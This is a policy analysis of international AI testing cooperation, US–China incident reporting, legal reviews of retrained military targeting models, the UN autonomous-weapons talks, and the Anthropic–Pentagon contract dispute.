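Governments launched an international network of AI testing institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In joint exercises, several institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare results. If one institute gets a much higher score than another, they can look for the cause in their software, instructions or grading. A 2025 exercise tested AI agents.

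Joint tests are harder to run for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because the best questions may be classified in the country that wrote them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) found that only a limited number of countries were exploring shared standards and tests for these weapons. Institutes could start by exchanging methods, such as how they choose experts and grade answers, without exchanging the questions.

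The *International AI Safety Report* reviews published research but doesn't include its own tests of models. A government without a testing institute can use it to learn what the evidence supports. For example, some companies tested their models in 2025 and couldn't rule out that the models could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. But a yearly report can't provide timely warnings, because models can improve a great deal between editions.

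The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and summarise research without prescribing policy. The same resolution created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Both cover only non-military uses of AI. The panel could therefore study whether a chatbot helps people with chemistry, but not the targeting software on a drone. It has broader political support than the institutes' network, but it has no right to examine unreleased models.

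### The World Internet Conference reports

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, proposed a transnational monitoring network in its 2025 report. A second report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, followed in 2026. The two can look as if they were published at the same time because the first reached a preprint server only in November 2026.

People from China and abroad worked on both reports. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led them. People at Chinese institutions did most of the writing, including researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the first report and Renmin University for the second. Contributors included Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, and foreign experts such as Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton. The second report also lists two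 people from SaferAI, which graded the companies' safety frameworks. It carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the position of any institution or country, so neither report should be read as Chinese government policy.

Under the 2025 proposal, countries and companies would share information about the capabilities of frontier models and about safety incidents, within a framework such as the United Nations. They would also regularly run joint tests and publish the results. In cases of extreme danger, countries would have a way to act together quickly, for example by suspending hazardous research or halting a deployment. The proposal uses the IAEA's reporting system and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as precedents.

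The network would fill a gap, because no existing body collects warnings from both American and Chinese developers. But the proposal doesn't settle the hardest details, such as who would decide that a danger was extreme, or what would happen to a country that ignored a request to stop. It suggests that international conventions could gradually create duties for member states, which would probably take years.

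The 2026 report starts by assessing how prepared 24 countries are to manage the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August. More than half took part fairly steadily in international mechanisms. At most seven countries (fewer than 30 per cent) had comparable arrangements for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

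This method can't detect secret arrangements between allies, and the study leaves out military AI. The study also warns against extending its results to other countries. Still, the pattern is believable, since joining a forum commits a government to much less than promising to report its own companies' failures.

*Continuous Monitoring and Interdisciplinary Governance of AI for Weapons Risks* recommends starting with shared testing methods and joint evaluations, and later exploring whether countries could accept each other's results. Countries would name specialist contacts for emergencies and agree on when to alert them and how fast to respond. The paper also suggests exploring hardware attestation, a way to prove facts about a computer or the software it is running. This could let an inspector check a company's claims without seeing its secrets, but only on computers whose owners cooperate.

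### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are trying a narrower approach through direct talks. Their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, which the Chinese side called candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

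It is unclear whether that meeting took place. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech reported on 11 November that the two countries had established the dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Neither government seems to have publicly confirmed a meeting since then.

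The White House announcement also gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify a warning or what each side would have to share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and have technical staff to handle the messages. He thought an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

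The United States isn't ready to warn China about AI incidents. The laws in California, New York and Illinois generally don't cover near misses, and companies send their incident reports to state officials, so the federal government might not know there was anything to tell China. A warning about weapons would also be more sensitive than one about a runaway AI agent, because it could reveal what an American model can do.

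Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow. He may be right, but even a small agreement can be useful. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese power company by accident, a quick message could keep Beijing from treating it as a deliberate attack. The two countries' leaders had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

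### Extend the old bodies or build a new one?

Sofi wants developers to submit their evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside expert body, and wants formal channels between developers and institutions such as the OPCW. The case for using existing bodies is strongest in chemistry, because the OPCW has inspectors, laboratories and rules for handling confidential information, and almost every country is a member. AI companies have also been willing to talk to it. IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture took part in an OPCW expert meeting in April 2024, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental organisation.

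The drawback of working through treaties is that it is slow. A single member can block an amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention by voting against it. Members could avoid an amendment by requiring companies to report under national law and forwarding the results to the OPCW, but many would have to write those laws first. Each treaty body also covers only its own type of weapon, so a developer might have to explain the same model to several organisations, and none of them would cover cyberattacks.

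A club of testing institutes could move faster because its members already test models and need no treaty to compare results. But it would depend on the same voluntary access to models that its members rely on now. The White House's reported attempt to delay AISI's access to new models suggests that even close allies may not share access. A club without China would also lack inside information about the Chinese developers of many of the strongest open-weight models.

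| | Extending treaty bodies | A club of testing institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Needed from states | Agreement on a wider role, money for AI specialists, and national laws that make companies report | Funded institutes, a shared test procedure, and a promise not to withhold models from each other |
| Needed from companies | Confidential test results on the weapon each body covers | Early access for several institutes, including to versions without safeguards |
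| Main advantage | Legal standing and nearly universal membership | Speed and technical skill |
| Main weakness | Slow decisions and one type of weapon each | Few members and no legal power |

Deciding which countries can join a treaty body also involves a trade-off. The 2025 World Internet Conference report cites a UN count in which 118 of 193 member states had taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. These countries have little reason to trust a body they can't join. Most also lack the ability to judge claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances, which the Federation of American Scientists thinks every government needs. A treaty body could give them some of that ability. But each additional government that sees a detailed finding about a model's weapons-relevant capabilities makes it more likely that the finding will reach someone who wants to use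 it.

For now, the club of institutes is the better place to test models, but it should share what it learns about chemical weapons with the OPCW. The institutes could give the OPCW's specialists a confidential summary of each joint chemistry test, leaving out the questions and the most dangerous answers. This would require the consent of the governments and companies involved, but no treaty amendment. The institutes have no equivalent group of specialists to send summaries to in biology, which is a good reason for members of the Biological Weapons Convention to create the permanent scientific body that the experts in Trieste rehearsed.

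## How are autonomous weapons reviewed as their AI changes?

Most states have a legal duty to check that a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The United States also requires its own tests and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials. These checks work best for weapons that stay the same after approval. No state seems to have published a clear rule on how much a retrained targeting model can change before it needs another review.

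### Article 36 reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own review and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

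Lawyers can judge most bombs from their design and expected effects, but an autonomous weapon's software performs some of the tasks that the law expects of soldiers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Lawyers therefore need to know how often the software makes mistakes, and in what conditions.

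In 2006 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, advised states to review weapons again after modifying them. The advice isn't binding, and it came before armies had targeting models that engineers could retrain within days.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in WTOP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). It doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 edition, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon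 system".

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons systems requires realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must also review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

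According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires a system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. A weapon that has already passed senior review also needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required a review of the directive every year after that. No new edition seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the policy. A yearly review should help the policy keep up with the technology, but it wouldn't require any particular weapon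 to be retested by a set date.

The Pentagon's doctrine on choosing targets also suggests where the policy is going. An unannounced revision in April envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. At present, a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future systems.

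In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews of these weapons within ten days of getting the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay, which is reasonable because troops under drone attack are in danger while they wait for approval.

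### One targeting model after approval

An invented example shows where the rules become unclear. An army buys an attack drone with a model that finds armoured vehicles in camera images. An operator launches the drone, and it chooses its own target. In tests in northern European woodland, the model recognised 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and mistook 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. Lawyers and senior officials approve the drone for use in an area near the front line that most civilians have left.

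**A data update.** Six months later the enemy covers its vehicles with new camouflage nets, and the model begins to miss them. Engineers add 5,000 pictures of netted vehicles and retrain it. It now finds 96 per cent of armoured vehicles, but it has learned to treat netting as a sign of a tank. As a result, it mistakes 4 per cent of civilian vehicles for targets, mainly farm lorries with covered loads. A test that measured only the share of armoured vehicles the model found would show an improvement.

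The rules don't settle whether the army needs a new review. Under Article 36, it could argue that this is the same weapon doing the same job. Under Directive 3000.09, the update would need testing, but a new senior review would depend on whether the algorithm now differs "substantially". Officials could honestly disagree about that, because the engineers changed only the numbers the model learned, not the code. Under the wording in Hegseth's memo, the army would have to repeat the safety review only if the change created new risk, but it would find out about the lorries only by testing. OpenAI's rule on minor updates to its general-purpose models has the same problem.

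Some testing after every update is therefore unavoidable, and it takes a lot of examples. If a new version makes no mistakes on n civilian vehicles, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below roughly:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

To show that the error rate is below 1 per cent, they need to test about 300 civilian vehicles without a mistake, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. Automated tests on stored pictures can do this overnight, if the pictures resemble what the drone will see.

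**Unfamiliar terrain.** Suppose the engineers fix the problem with the lorries, and the model returns to its approved error rates. The army then sends the drones, with the same software, to a desert border with a busy road. The table shows what the model would do with 1,000 vehicles in each place, first assuming its accuracy stays the same and then assuming it drops somewhat because the model has never seen dust or desert paint.

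| Invented example | Armoured and civilian vehicles present | Armoured vehicles chosen as targets | Civilian vehicles chosen as targets | Civilian share of all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodland front (95% and 1%) | 800 and 200 | 760 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Desert road, same accuracy (95% and 1%) | 20 and 980 | 19 | about 10 | 34% |
| Desert road, lower accuracy (80% and 5%) | 20 and 980 | 16 | 49 | 75% |

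Even if the model works as well as before, a third of its targets are now civilian, because nearly all the vehicles on the road are civilian. The weapon could therefore be unlawful here even if it was lawful in the woodland.

On a narrow reading, Article 36 requires no new review, since the army has no new weapon. Commanders still have to obey the rest of the law of war, but they may not know how the model performs in the desert. Directive 3000.09 is better here because it lists the intended environment among the things that can make a new review necessary, though somebody still has to decide that the difference is substantial. Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons requires approvers to use tests and approvals from other parts of the government when commanders face the same threat. That saves time, but a model can make very different errors against the same threat in different terrain.

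If the model kept learning from each flight, there would be no obvious moment for a review. The army could freeze the model between scheduled tests, or compare it with the approved version after a fixed number of flights. It could also specify the terrain, the likely share of civilian vehicles and the highest acceptable error rate in the original approval. Going outside any of these conditions would then trigger a review without a dispute over wording.

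Updates will probably become more frequent. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth plans a command that would let troops and engineers "rapidly iterate" together, though it isn't due to exist until about September 2027.

### The Simmons-Edler proposal

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern AI weapons need rules of their own. The group that wrote it includes neuroscientists at Harvard and a specialist at the US Army War College. They point out that these weapons are harder to predict than simpler automatic ones because AI models can fail suddenly in conditions they weren't trained for, get worse after deployment and make decisions that operators can't explain.

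They would judge a military system by its behaviour instead of by labels such as "fully autonomous". A system would get extra oversight if it met both of these criteria:

1. It needs machine learning to function, and the learning brings risks such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment or failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
2. At least one capability that needs machine learning helps to decide, or gives advice on, the use of lethal force, with some autonomy and with or without human oversight.

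They criticize Directive 3000.09 for setting sensible goals without saying how those goals apply to a model that changes. It calls for review after model updates but doesn't define a "substantial" update or say how often officials should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. The invented drone example suggests that this gap is real. They found British guidance from 2024 stronger because it proposes certification, outside audits and barring commanders from delegating certain decisions to a machine. But it isn't binding, and it doesn't settle how to validate adaptive models either.

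One proposal is a voluntary international forum in which governments would agree on validation standards and revise them as new failures emerged. The standards would include benchmarks, limits on how much performance may drop in a new setting, and records of failures that appear only after deployment. Each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it wouldn't have to reveal secret details. The forum would be more like the bodies that maintain internet protocols than a treaty organisation.

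Like a group of AI testing institutes, the forum could act faster than a treaty body but would have little power over a government that tested its weapons poorly. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the forum could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but it's hard to see how it could verify anything if governments gave it no access to the tests or the weapons. Members could at least publish which tests they run and what would lead them to repeat a test.

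They don't think better testing is enough for every use of AI. They want to ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and to ban "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers. For command systems, they cite evidence that people trust fluent, confident advice too much.

### Do the criteria work?

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals. It needs no modern machine learning, so it does not meet the first criterion and gets no extra oversight. Russia's Lancet reportedly has AI-based targeting and has been common in Ukraine. If it needs that AI to find targets, it meets both criteria.

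The answer is less obvious for a munition that an operator can also steer by hand. Its maker could argue that the AI is optional and therefore not "necessary for system function". But the second criterion refers to any one capability that requires machine learning, so the sensible reading is that a single AI targeting mode is enough to meet it. Switching between manual and automatic modes then doesn't affect whether the munition meets the criterion. This is an advantage over definitions based on a weapon's degree of autonomy, which may change within a day.

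Some people will be dissatisfied with the Harpy result because the weapon, though predictable in that it goes to a radar signal, can't detect whether the radar is beside a hospital. The criteria identify risks that AI adds, and a weapon without those risks can still be dangerous to civilians.

Decision-support systems are harder to classify because they carry no explosives. A program might scan phone and drone data, rank suspected enemy fighters and show the list to an officer, who approves each strike. This isn't an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, since a person decides, but it clearly meets both criteria because it needs machine learning and advises on lethal force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and the American Project Maven among such command systems already in use.

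It makes sense for weapons reviews to include systems that list people as targets for an officer to approve. An officer under time pressure may approve nearly everyone on the list, and retraining the model that ranks targets could change who is on it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

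But the second criterion may include too much. A chatbot that summarises intelligence reports before a meeting about a strike also contributes to the decision, and an army could have hundreds of these. If all of them needed the full review, the reviewers would have less time for the tools that matter most. It would be more practical to limit the full review to software that names, ranks or locates particular targets, and give the rest a lighter check.

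### Bans, human judgement or better tests?

The ICRC and many campaigners want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ICRC would ban those that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. They mainly argue that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible and to apply rules that depend on circumstances, such as the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. According to Anews, the UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could get these weapons too.

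The United States relies on existing law, which covers autonomous weapons, and on human judgement in design, training, testing and the decision to deploy. Supporters say that a commander who understands a weapon well can exercise judgement before launching it, and that defences against missiles or swarms may have to react faster than any person could. Requiring direct human control could make such defences useless.

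Simmons-Edler and colleagues think both positions are too vague to apply, because nobody has said how to measure "meaningful" control in a fast battle, or how much judgement is "appropriate" when operators can't explain the model they are using. The researchers present testing as a way to make either principle enforceable. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the American definition could arguably include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

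Tests could establish that a model wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in a thousand, but they can't settle whether it is acceptable to let a machine choose people to kill. Someone who objects to that in principle would still object if the model made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. A ban would still require tests, because a software update could turn a drone that attacks only vehicles into one that attacks people, and inspectors would need to know what had changed. Repeated validation is therefore useful under any of the three positions, and governments could start it without first agreeing on the rest.

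### Military testing practices and confidence-building

American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years on a shared list of good practice. They met in "track 2" talks, unofficial meetings of academics and former officials. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the 22 practices they agreed on. Several would have helped the army with the invented drone:

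- test in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use
- test the whole system as well as its parts, including how people work with it
- look for hazards again before moving a system to a new setting, or when its surroundings change significantly
- keep checking after deployment that the system still meets its goals
- make sure the tests produce the evidence that lawyers need

The experts also recommended caution until states have more experience with these systems. It is encouraging that Chinese and American experts agreed on this much. But they weren't negotiating for their governments, and the practices contain no numbers, so what counts as a "significant" change in surroundings is as open to argument as the directive's "substantial" update or the memo's "material" change.

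Some of the practices would work as confidence-building measures, steps that rivals take to reassure each other without giving up weapons. States could publish part of their testing procedures, exchange lessons from accidents and agree on how to investigate serious incidents. An army that knows how its rival tests its border drones may be less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. These measures cost little and need no agreement on definitions. They reveal little about how well the weapons work, which makes them easier for armies to accept but limits how much reassurance they can give.

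### The UN talks and the military AI summits

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. It is separate from the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Before the convention's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026, an expert group of its member governments had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

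The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Russia's objections over procedure also forced organizers to cancel several formal meetings that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

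The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both views are partly right, because the expert group has a mandate to write an instrument for the first time, but the countries that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028.

Some observers and former officers say states should be ready to consider a new process outside the convention, InfoCom reports. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions used such processes in 1997 and 2008. They got strong treaties fairly quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. A separate treaty would therefore probably find many members, but it might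 leave out several of the countries that make the weapons.

Governments have also held three summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. About 60 countries endorsed a non-binding statement in The Hague in 2023, and about as many did so in Seoul the next year. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China did not, according to Reuters. Support for even voluntary principles seems to be weakening among the largest military powers.

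### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to put limits on the use of its AI in autonomous weapons into a contract with the Pentagon. Its account comes from a court petition it filed on 13 October 2026, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, but that September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

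The talks failed. In February 2026 President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and on 4 March Hegseth sent formal notices designating it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label, which is meant for threats such as foreign sabotage, bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Two courts have disagreed about the designations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one in August, finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In the opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority wrote that the department "reasonably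 feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it couldn't do authorised national security work. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels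 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the government.

Both the Pentagon and Anthropic have serious arguments. An elected government answers for how it fights a war, and an army can't easily make plans that depend on a supplier that may refuse a lawful task. But a supplier may know better than its customer that a model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, and a company is normally free to decide what it sells. If, as the Pentagon says, its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, the immediate disagreement was narrower than the lawsuits suggest. Anthropic was refusing something the Pentagon says it doesn't do now but wanted to keep as an option.

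Dialogue between government and industry went badly in this dispute. Two organisations that had worked together for months couldn't agree on two clauses, and the government responded with a measure meant for saboteurs. NSPM-11 has since made similar negotiations harder. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Other companies now have a strong reason not to disclose doubts about their models.

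According to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary, the memorandum also requires contracts that stop suppliers from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval. The concern behind that rule, that whoever can update a model can change what a weapon does, is also a reason for revalidation. Future contracts could bar suppliers from changing a deployed model without notice, and require the supplier and the military to rerun an agreed set of tests after every update. This would address the Pentagon's fear of hidden changes and give the supplier a way to report that a model isn't fit for a task. The supplier and the military would still have to settle who decides what the model may do.
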